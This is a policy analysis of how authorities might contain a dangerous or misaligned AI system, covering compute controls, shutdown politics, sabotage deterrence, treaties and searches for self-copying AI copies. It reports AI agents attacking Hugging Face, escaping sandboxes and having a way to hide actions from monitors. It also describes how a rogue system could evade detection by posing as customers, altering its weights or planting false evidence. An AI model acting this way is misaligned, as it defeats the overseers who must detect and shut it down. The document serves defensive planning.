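*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the US research institute RAND, models what happens when authorities try to keep a dangerous AI capability from spreading. In the model, each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, and the gap grows between the number who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate. Enforcement has to close that gap, which may eventually cost more than the authorities can sustain.

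Suppose five organisations would pay $1 billion for a capability, 50 would pay at least $100 million and 500 would pay at least $10 million, and the authorities are willing to let five have it. If the cost starts at $1 billion and falls by a factor of three each year, it reaches $100 million after about two years, and the authorities have to stop 45 organisations from getting the capability. After another two years they have to stop 495, even if no law has changed and no organisation has become more reckless.

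Sytsma concludes that measures such as export controls and rules on cloud access can delay the spread of a capability by raising its cost, but may not contain it permanently. In the example, a measure that doubled the cost would delay each stage by less than eight months, or by two months if the cost were falling by a factor of 60 each year. Raising the cost also deters only actors for whom the capability is barely worth its price.

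Falling costs do not make failure certain, because in Sytsma's model control fails only if several conditions hold together, and policy can influence most of them. Authorities can gain more time by investing in enforcement whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. Sending inspectors to every site gets expensive, since twice as many sites need about twice as many inspectors. A location check built into every new chip would cost much less for each additional owner.

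Sytsma recommends using the extra time to develop defences and to control the other things people need to cause harm with an AI capability. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials, which could stay scarce even after the AI model became easy to get.

The model deliberately reduces each actor's decision to a value and a cost, so it fits a criminal group or a company better than a government that fears a rival and would pay almost anything to keep up. It also describes actors who want to acquire an AI capability, whereas a misaligned system already has its own capabilities and needs only chips to keep running. Controls on laboratory materials could stop such a system from making a weapon but not from continuing to run.

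### Why the number may stay manageable for a while

Only a few developers have the newest capabilities at first, partly because the largest clusters keep growing. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Few organisations can match the largest sites, so authorities would need to visit only a handful of developers to examine the most capable new models.

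This advantage may not last long. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that three years of US chip controls did not create a lasting gap, and that Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are now at or near the frontier. The article can't show how large the gap would have been without the controls. But even on Epoch AI's cyber measure, the lead over open-weight models is only about six months. That might be enough time for authorities to test a new model and warn others about it, but hardly enough to build an international inspection system.

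Chip production gives authorities a longer-lasting advantage. Barnett expects the supply chain to stay concentrated for some time, because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Authorities could count new chips at the same few factories no matter how many AI projects there were. Sytsma's model favours this kind of enforcement.

Barnett also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies instead. Thousands of organisations could then use AI chips while the hardware stayed in a small number of data centres that authorities could track. This would build on the existing concentration of chips among five large owners. A cloud company can also use software to check all its customers.

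Renting reduces the number of buildings to watch, but not the number of customers, and any customer could be a front company for a misaligned system. The policy would also have to reach buyers outside the large cloud companies' main markets. Barnett notes that most AI chips are in US data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

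## What would cutting off compute cost politically and militarily?

As long as most AI chips sit in a few large data centres, the people who run those sites can switch off a dangerous system there, but they may not want to. A company that stops its own system loses time and money. A government that stops a domestic company's system also takes a service away from the company's customers. A state that wants an ally to switch off chips has to persuade or pressure it, and a state that acts against a rival power risks war.

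### Companies that stop their own systems

OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. In its research clusters, it stopped jobs in which frontier models ran code or used tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each one before letting it resume. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, but it still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

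The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

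OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By 1 December, AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses had not delayed OpenAI for long.

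Figures given earlier allow a rough estimate of the cost of a pause like this. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. At a rent of $2.50 to $4 an hour each, leaving all of them idle for 11 days would waste $570 million to $920 million. This range could be too high, because OpenAI probably kept many of them busy and pays less than the usual rent, or too low, because it may have had more chips by September.

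A company can act on weak evidence when it only has to stop one job. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring behind these alerts adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers. Stopping a whole product would take stronger evidence, since customers would leave and investors would object. Neither pause took away the models OpenAI's customers were already using.

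Managers can also refuse to pause, or end a pause early, without asking anyone outside the company. They may be tempted to if a rival is close behind.

### What governments can order

A government can overrule a company's managers if the law lets it. The European Union has the most explicit power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. It can fine a company that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers concern models on the EU market, so they would do little about a model that an American company runs only for its own staff in California.

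In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks and restored it after changing its privacy notices and controls. Few organisations depended on ChatGPT then, so the episode is weak evidence of how disruptive a month without it would be now.

The United States has no federal law specifically for shutting down a dangerous AI system, but officials could try to adapt older laws. If the threat comes largely from abroad, emergency economic powers let the president block transactions that involve foreign parties. The Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities during a war or threat of war, though a company could dispute whether a data centre counts as one. In one case, export controls led Anthropic to suspend customers' access to Mythos 5, but they did not make Anthropic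 stop running the model on its own chips.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The rules cover services offered to the public, so they exempt models a company uses only for research. In practice, Chinese officials have much more power over companies than these rules give them. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove its app, and new users could not download it for about 18 months.

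All three governments therefore have clearer powers over products than over a company's internal systems. This gap is serious because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

Governments also have to decide when to use their powers. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no consensus on the best warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system, and finds that companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk. Unless governments set a threshold in advance, officials would have to argue during the emergency about how much evidence is enough to act, with the company's lawyers and customers taking part.

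The US government has shown little desire to stop its own companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". They also cite a September 2026 news report in which he said the country needs only a smart president to rein in AI. The export controls on Mythos 5 show that officials may still act against a single model, if only for a few weeks.

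### Dependence and lobbying

Barnett expects shutdowns to become politically harder as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. People may also come to rely on AI companions, or support AI because it has helped find new medicines. He thinks the immediate harm from restraint would probably still be smaller than the risks of continuing, but voters would feel that harm first.

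The evidence that such dependence already exists is mixed. Most organisations say they use AI, but this doesn't show how many would have to stop work without it. Some users protested to keep GPT-4o, though OpenAI eventually withdrew it. A sudden, long outage of the leading models would be a better test, but none has yet happened on a large scale.

A 2024 software failure suggests how disruptive cutting off compute could be. In July of that year, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Few people had thought of CrowdStrike as essential to air travel. Officials might likewise find out which hospitals or power companies depend on an AI model only after they switch it off.

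The harm from a shutdown also depends on whether customers have something else to use. If only the newest model is suspect, its developer can move everyone to an older one, and most customers will get a somewhat worse service instead of losing it entirely. If the developer trained all its models in a similar way and no longer trusts any of them, customers will need a rival's model, and the rival may not have enough chips to serve them. Governments could reduce the harm from a future shutdown by making hospitals, banks and electricity companies practise working without AI.

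AI companies can also make it politically harder to cut off compute by lobbying against it. Barnett notes that the people who lead them tend to believe in building advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from it. The clearest example of such lobbying is over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some academics and members of Congress also opposed it, so the companies' influence on the veto is hard to measure.

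The companies' political spending has since grown. In 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Barnett also cites a case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. This is good evidence that companies will spend money to avoid regulation, but weaker evidence that they would resist an order to stop a system that had plainly escaped their control, since the system would endanger their own staff and property.

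A misaligned system would benefit from dependence on AI and from lobbying by AI companies without having to cause either, but it could also help its developer write arguments against regulation.

### Pressing an ally

Much of the world's AI compute belongs to American companies, some of which have data centres abroad. The US government could order such a company to switch off a site in an allied country without asking the ally first. The ally would lose services it depends on, and would have had no part in judging the evidence for the shutdown.

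Something similar happened on a small scale in India in July 2025, when new EU sanctions led Microsoft to cut off Nayara Energy, an oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services within days. A host government that objected more strongly could take over a data centre or send police to keep it running.

An ally can refuse to restrict technology that its own companies control. The Netherlands is the best example of an ally that agreed. Under US pressure, it never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some older ones. ASML lost sales, and the Dutch government had to defend the policy to both ASML and China. The restrictions took years to negotiate and applied to future sales. An ally that had to switch off chips its own hospitals and banks were using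 would give up much more, and would probably want to see for itself the evidence that this was necessary. If that evidence came from spying, the state asking for the shutdown might be unwilling to show it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rival powers are the states least likely to switch off an AI system at another state's request. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states instead threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

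The argument starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could dominate all the others. Its rivals would therefore rather disable the project than let it finish. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and fire missiles at data centres as a last resort. A state that expected this would have less reason to start the project. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of striking back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would attack first to prevent a dangerous system from being built.

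Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to agree on the order of these steps and to let each other inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that large AI projects are easy targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too big and hot to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies have weak security.

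*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is mainly about the difficulty of detecting a rival's progress toward superintelligence. A state that saw China stockpiling chips might think China was close to superintelligence when it was only preparing a national cloud service. The state might also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms leave few traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than comparable American ones. If each side thinks the other may strike on a suspicion, each has a reason to strike first.

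False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because most projects are not about to produce a catastrophe. Suppose a state watches 50 foreign projects, one of which is truly dangerous. Its analysts have a 90 percent chance of recognising the dangerous one and a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing each of the other 49. On average they will accuse 0.9 dangerous projects and 2.45 harmless ones, so if the state sabotaged every project they accused, about 73 percent of its targets would be harmless.

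The threshold for an attack is another weak point. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis points out that a threat works only if both sides know what will trigger it and can tell when it has happened. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the trigger. But companies are automating research gradually, so a state could approach the limit in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Automated research might also lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Inspections would help, but Abecassis calls the plan circular because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening attacks, and they could justify those attacks only with information from inspections.

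Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one made before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke centrifuges in Iran, probably destroyed only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips may be spread over many sites with different owners and hardware, and an owner who noticed an attack could protect the remaining chips by cutting the power. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. He admits this is a small sample.

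If sabotage only delays a project, a state that wants to stop it has to threaten something worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects became well protected against covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack can cause trouble later, because a state might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had damaged its systems, and both sides could then expect to win.

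Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They cite forecasts that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals, for example, have never said precisely which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them.

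States would probably consider sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed it, but that doesn't show sabotage would work. Leaving the threshold for a response vague is also harder for AI than for a power grid, because everyone can see a blackout.

MAIM would help even less against misaligned systems that are already running. It deters governments, which have cities and data centres to lose. A government that did not know its model was misaligned would see no reason to stop using it, and might think another state's warning was a trick to slow it down. Attacks on its data centres might then lead the government to hide the model, protect it better or use it to help defend the country.

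Some researchers would rather make states less afraid of one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive war by convincing foreign governments that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the country's AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. But backup sites and spare power could also make it harder for the country's own government to shut down a misaligned system.

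### What military strikes have achieved

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes several times, with mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither country struck back at the time. Syria did not rebuild, but Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and inspectors only learned how far it had got after the 1991 Gulf War.

In June 2025 the United States bombed Fordow and two other nuclear sites in Iran. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar the next day, after giving warning, and the fighting soon stopped. The strikes damaged the buildings, but inspectors could not confirm afterwards where Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was, and that was the material that mattered most. A model's weights would be even harder to account for after a strike on a data center.

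The United States and Israel bombed Iran again in 2026, and this time Iran's retaliation damaged data centres. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* calls this one of the first direct hits on a major cloud company's data centre during military action. The drones caused fires, and the water used to put them out did further damage. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders and did not protect the sites from drones.

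Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, a claim that TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes to Iranian state-linked media. Drones that cost far less than a data centre can evidently disable one for months.

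The strikes did much less to stop the computing. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as local and limited. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, and it designs its services so that losing one site matters little. A misaligned system with access to several regions could move the same way. To cut it off by force, a state would have to destroy many sites at nearly the same time, or destroy the only site running the system before it had copied itself elsewhere.

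The Gulf attacks also show that retaliation for a strike might fall on countries that took no part in it. Iran hit an American company's buildings in countries that had not bombed Iran. If the United States attacked a Chinese data centre, China could retaliate against American-owned sites in Asia, or blockade Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A blockade would do far more damage than the loss of one data centre, and would harm countries that had no say in the decision to strike.

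### Enforcement by treaty

A treaty could spread the burden of enforcement and make an attack less likely to start a war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone who owned more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them at a monitored site.

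The coalition would first use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against a country that refused to comply. If those failed, it would disrupt the country's AI development. Scher and colleagues argue that enforcement has to reach every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

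A small country that faced the United States and China together could not expect protection from either, so it would be much more likely to back down. The treaty would help less if one of the two broke it, because both would sit on its governing council and no coalition could force either to comply without risking the war the treaty was meant to prevent.

The treaty would also hurt its members. Scher and colleagues concede that members would give up useful AI and expose secrets to inspectors, the United States would lose its lead, and financial markets would suffer. They say the political will for it does not yet exist. To limit the harm, they would let people keep using today's models, which they consider safe. If some of the models in use were misaligned, the coalition would have to stop those too, and members would lose services they already relied on.

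### Would alarmed leaders enforce a ban?

Barnett lists weak enforcement as one way governments could lose control, because leaders may be unwilling to use force. He adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. But the two decisions carry different political and military risks, so a leader could be worried enough to make one and not the other.

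A simple calculation shows how far apart they could be. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, a little less than a year of the world's economic output, and that acting would halve the chance of it. Acting is worthwhile if it costs less than $50 trillion multiplied by the chance of catastrophe. The costs in the table are invented. The cost of the strike is based on a 10 percent chance of a war that does $20 trillion of damage.

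| Action | Assumed cost | Chance of catastrophe that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A company pauses its own system | $1 billion | 0.002% |
| A government shuts down a domestic service | $100 billion | 0.2% |
| A state presses an ally to do so | $300 billion | 0.6% |
| A state strikes a rival's data centres | $2 trillion | 4% |

A leader who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent would shut down a domestic service and press allies to do the same, but would not bomb a rival. Barnett's reply holds only for leaders who are much more worried than that. The company's threshold is also misleadingly low, because it includes harm to the whole world. If the managers counted only the loss of their own company, worth perhaps $1 trillion, the chance of catastrophe would have to reach 0.2 percent before a pause was worth $1 billion to them.

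Disagreement about the danger makes enforcement even harder. If American and Chinese leaders both put the danger at 10 percent, each government would stop its own systems and neither would have to threaten the other. Force becomes relevant when one government puts the danger at 10 percent and the other thinks there is almost none. The second government would then see an attack on its data centres as plain aggression and be more likely to retaliate.

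Experts already disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A president could find respected advisers on either side of almost any threshold in the table.

Clearer evidence or a serious accident could bring leaders closer together. But if the system is copying itself while they wait for that evidence, a strike may remove less of the danger. If it could remove only a tenth of the danger by then, instead of half, the strike would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 20 percent.

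## Could copies running in many places be shut down?

Suppose 1,000 copies of a misaligned system are running on rented, stolen and donated chips in 40 countries. No single owner could switch them all off. To shut the system down, people would have to work out that an AI system was responsible, find the copies, get each owner or government to act, and keep the system from being restarted from stored weights.

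### Recognising that an AI system is responsible

RAND has simulated this situation in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and each group had two hours to recommend a response.

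In the first half, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States would find it very hard to mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

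Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The second half was set a week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories. All four groups wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also thought cooperation with China was vital and said a private channel for discussing rogue AI should exist before a crisis.

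Many participants doubted that any response would work, but this was partly because the agents in the scenario had already spread almost everywhere. The exercise also could not show whether a government would identify an AI attacker, because the organisers supplied the answer. It is better evidence of how much harm misidentifying the attacker could do.

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it could search the agents' files. Investigators would have less evidence if the copies were running on strangers' computers. A system whose only goal was to survive might never do anything that looked like an attack, and a more aggressive one might plant false evidence that a foreign army was responsible.

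Delay gives the system time to copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, 10 copies would become 1,280 during the week that passes in the exercise. But those copies would need about 20,000 H100s, so a shortage of accessible chips might slow the system more than anything officials did that week.

### Finding the copies

The closest precedent is the removal of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. One of the largest was Emotet, whose operators broke into computers and sold the access to other gangs. It infected more than 1.6 million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* explains that FBI agents identified these computers by getting into Emotet's servers abroad, so they did not have to search each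 home and office.

A large AI model has far fewer places to hide than Emotet, which could run on an ordinary office computer. Investigators could start with AI chip sales records, which show who bought most of the chips. Each copy of a 1-terabyte model would also draw about 17 kilowatts and keep expensive chips busy, and the chips' owner can measure both.

The five largest owners, with 71 percent of the chips, could use software to check all their machines at once. They could stop every job that no known customer would vouch for and restart the machines from clean software. If copies were spread in proportion to chips, this would remove about 710 of the 1,000 copies. But a system that expected such a search would prefer to run on smaller owners' machines, and might pose as a known customer.

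Smaller owners outside China have about 250,000 groups of sixteen chips, and checking them all would take much longer. If 100 inspectors each checked ten groups a day, they would need 250 days. In that time, a copy could move to a machine they had already inspected. To prevent this, the owners would have to search at about the same time, or block large outgoing transfers until everyone had finished.

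If the system trained a smaller successor that could run on one gaming graphics card, the scarcity of chips would no longer help investigators, who would have to search millions of home computers.

### Getting owners and governments to act

Police took down the Emotet malware network without having to persuade the owner of each infected computer. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes the operation, which was carried out by authorities in eight countries, including Ukraine and the United States. Emotet's operators used several hundred servers around the world to control the infected computers and help the network survive attempts to remove it. In January 2021, the police took over these servers from the inside and redirected the infected computers to police-controlled servers.

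HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021) reports that German police then used the criminals' equipment to send a program through Emotet's network that uninstalled the malware from infected devices on 25 April. For the cleanup to work, most victims did not need to know that their computers had been part of a botnet.

This worked because the infected computers got their commands from central servers. Copies of an AI system might not need such servers, because each copy has the full weights and can make its own decisions. If copies did rely on a shared server, taking it over could reveal where they were, just as OpenAI could read its agents' messages in the package store. A capable system would have reason to avoid relying on one, or to make its copies reject commands without the right digital signature.

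Without a central server, investigators would need help from the computers' owners, and some might refuse. Emotet's victims had nothing to lose by its removal, but a company that rents chips to an AI system's front company would lose a paying customer, and a person who admires the system may be running it on purpose. Smith and colleagues' participants also thought the US government was poorly prepared to shut down infected robots and other machines, partly because many came from foreign manufacturers. The government would have to rely on private companies even to learn what was happening on their networks.

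A foreign government might refuse to shut down the copies in its territory. It might doubt the evidence that the system is misaligned, or be using the system, and forcing it to act could mean sanctions or war. Meanwhile, those copies could spread back to countries that had removed theirs.

### Three worldwide options

If owners and governments would not act in time, one country might look for a way to stop every copy by itself. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three ways the United States might try this: nuclear explosions in space, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent against the system. Vermeer assumes the system threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, which might make extreme harm from the response acceptable.

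**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces a very fast electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin some small components.

Each explosion would produce a field above 75 percent of that peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at this strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

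Even then, the chips might survive. A metal-sided building without windows would cut the pulse's field to a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse would be more likely to damage the power grid, which might stop the chips but would also leave people without electricity. Nobody can know the full effect without setting off a real explosion. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

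The option therefore makes sense only if the pulse would harm the AI system more than the people fighting it. That is doubtful if the system has shielded machines or backups, because a hard drive in a metal cabinet could preserve the weights while hospitals and telephone networks failed.

**Internet shutdown.** Cutting connections would stop copies from spreading or coordinating over the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

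The largest network operators announce which internet addresses they can reach. If they all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly all of the internet would become unreachable. But to do this, the US government would need control of almost all of these operators, many of which are abroad. Automatic systems might also restore the announcements, and a capable AI system might find routes through smaller networks.

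A second target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical choice. However, other servers keep copies of the translations, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. An AI system could also avoid lookups by storing the numerical addresses it needed.

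Governments could also disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks link up. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Some data would still get through on private cables and satellites.

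Any of these methods could interrupt banking, emergency services and the control of power and water systems, and the harm would grow the longer the shutdown lasted. Each copy would still keep running on its own chips. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the system, and people would have to organise the rest of the work without the internet. Carlsmith had suggested that destroying all of a system's backups might require shutting down the internet, but on Vermeer's analysis even that would not destroy them.

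**Specialised AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of software that could spread to the computers where the rogue system runs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves and use up computing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue system. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue system and delete it.

An AI built to hunt down a rogue system would have far more compute, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue system had to find chips wherever it could. But people would have to limit the hunter's independence to keep control of it, and those limits might make it too weak to win. If they gave it more freedom, it might go rogue too. Another option is digital vermin, which are self-replicating programs that would compete with the rogue system for computing resources. They could have a built-in off switch, but the rogue system might find and use it.

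Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are so speculative that he gives no estimate of their effect. They could also cause damage. In August 2003, someone released Welchia, a simpler self-copying program that removed another one, called Blaster, and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw both used. Welchia sent out so much traffic looking for new computers that it disrupted networks.

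Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by sending hunters first and cutting the internet afterwards. The hunters would have to go first because they also need connections to reach their targets.

He calls his study preliminary and limits it to methods that one country could use quickly across the whole world. It therefore leaves out cutting power to individual data centres and isolating parts of a network, which he expects to be important in any real response. His doubts about the three options are thus weak evidence against a planned shutdown at many sites. If governments agreed in advance on who would switch off which data centres, they could act together within hours and avoid most of the harm to everyone else. A system that depends on large groups of scarce chips would be especially vulnerable to such a shutdown.

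### Return from stored weights

Emotet came back less than ten months after the takedown. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports new infected emails on 15 November 2021. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers it already controlled. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues report that TrickBot had itself stayed active after an earlier takedown. The new Emotet network did not seem large at first, and The Record predicted that Emotet would have great difficulty regaining its old size within months.

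The police had removed Emotet from its victims' computers, but people who knew how to run it were still free and had an ally with access to other machines. HKCERT mentions only two arrests. A misaligned AI system could return in the same way if another system or a human supporter had kept its weights. It would need less help than Emotet did, because the weights contain the operator's skills as well as the program.

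Searching running chips would not find weights stored on an unplugged hard drive, so keeping the system from returning means controlling what can start running. Owners of AI chips could repair the flaws the system had used, check new customers and refuse to run files that matched the known weights. The last check is easy to evade, since changing a single weight produces a different file. Emotet's operators used a similar method, and Eurojust notes that such programs change their code to get past antivirus software. Owners would have to compare the models more closely or recognise the system by its behaviour.

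If the system's weights were already public, anyone could restore it from an ordinary download. Even then, time might help the defenders. A copy restored after two years would face newer defences and stronger rivals, although it might also have more chips to run on.

### Eradication and limiting scale

Eradicating the system means leaving no running copy and no stored weights from which it could return. Limiting its scale means keeping the number of running copies low enough that they cannot do much harm. Eradication is far harder. Suppose investigators have an independent 99 percent chance of finding each of 1,000 running copies. On average they will miss ten, and their chance of finding every copy is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 95 percent chance of finding them all, they would need to reduce their chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 20,000.

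Repeated searches could remove every running copy, even if each search misses some, as long as they remove copies faster than the survivors replace them. Suppose the number of copies triples each month and a search then removes 90 percent of them. Starting from 1,000 copies, 300 would remain after one month and, on average, fewer than one after six.

But the copies that survive a search are likely to be the best hidden, and they can learn from the ones that investigators caught. If each search therefore removed only 70 percent of the remaining copies, about 530 would be left after six months. If each removed 50 percent, more than 11,000 would be left. Ordinary malicious software adapts too, but usually its human operators have to notice a defence and write new code. Copies of an AI system might do this themselves, in a different way on each machine.

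Restricting chips makes weak searches more effective. If the system could grow by only half each month instead of tripling, searches that removed 50 percent of copies each month would bring 1,000 copies down to about 180 in six months. Guarding idle chips and checking customers would still be useful after a system had escaped, because both would slow its growth.

The evidence makes limiting the number of running copies much more plausible than eradicating them. The Emotet operation broke up a network of more than a million computers, and the network that succeeded it started small. Vermeer finds that an internet shutdown could at best contain an AI system, and that the tools meant to eradicate one do not yet exist. Running copies of a large model also need chips, electricity and money, which makes them easier to detect as they multiply, but the model's weights can be stored on a drive without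 those resources.

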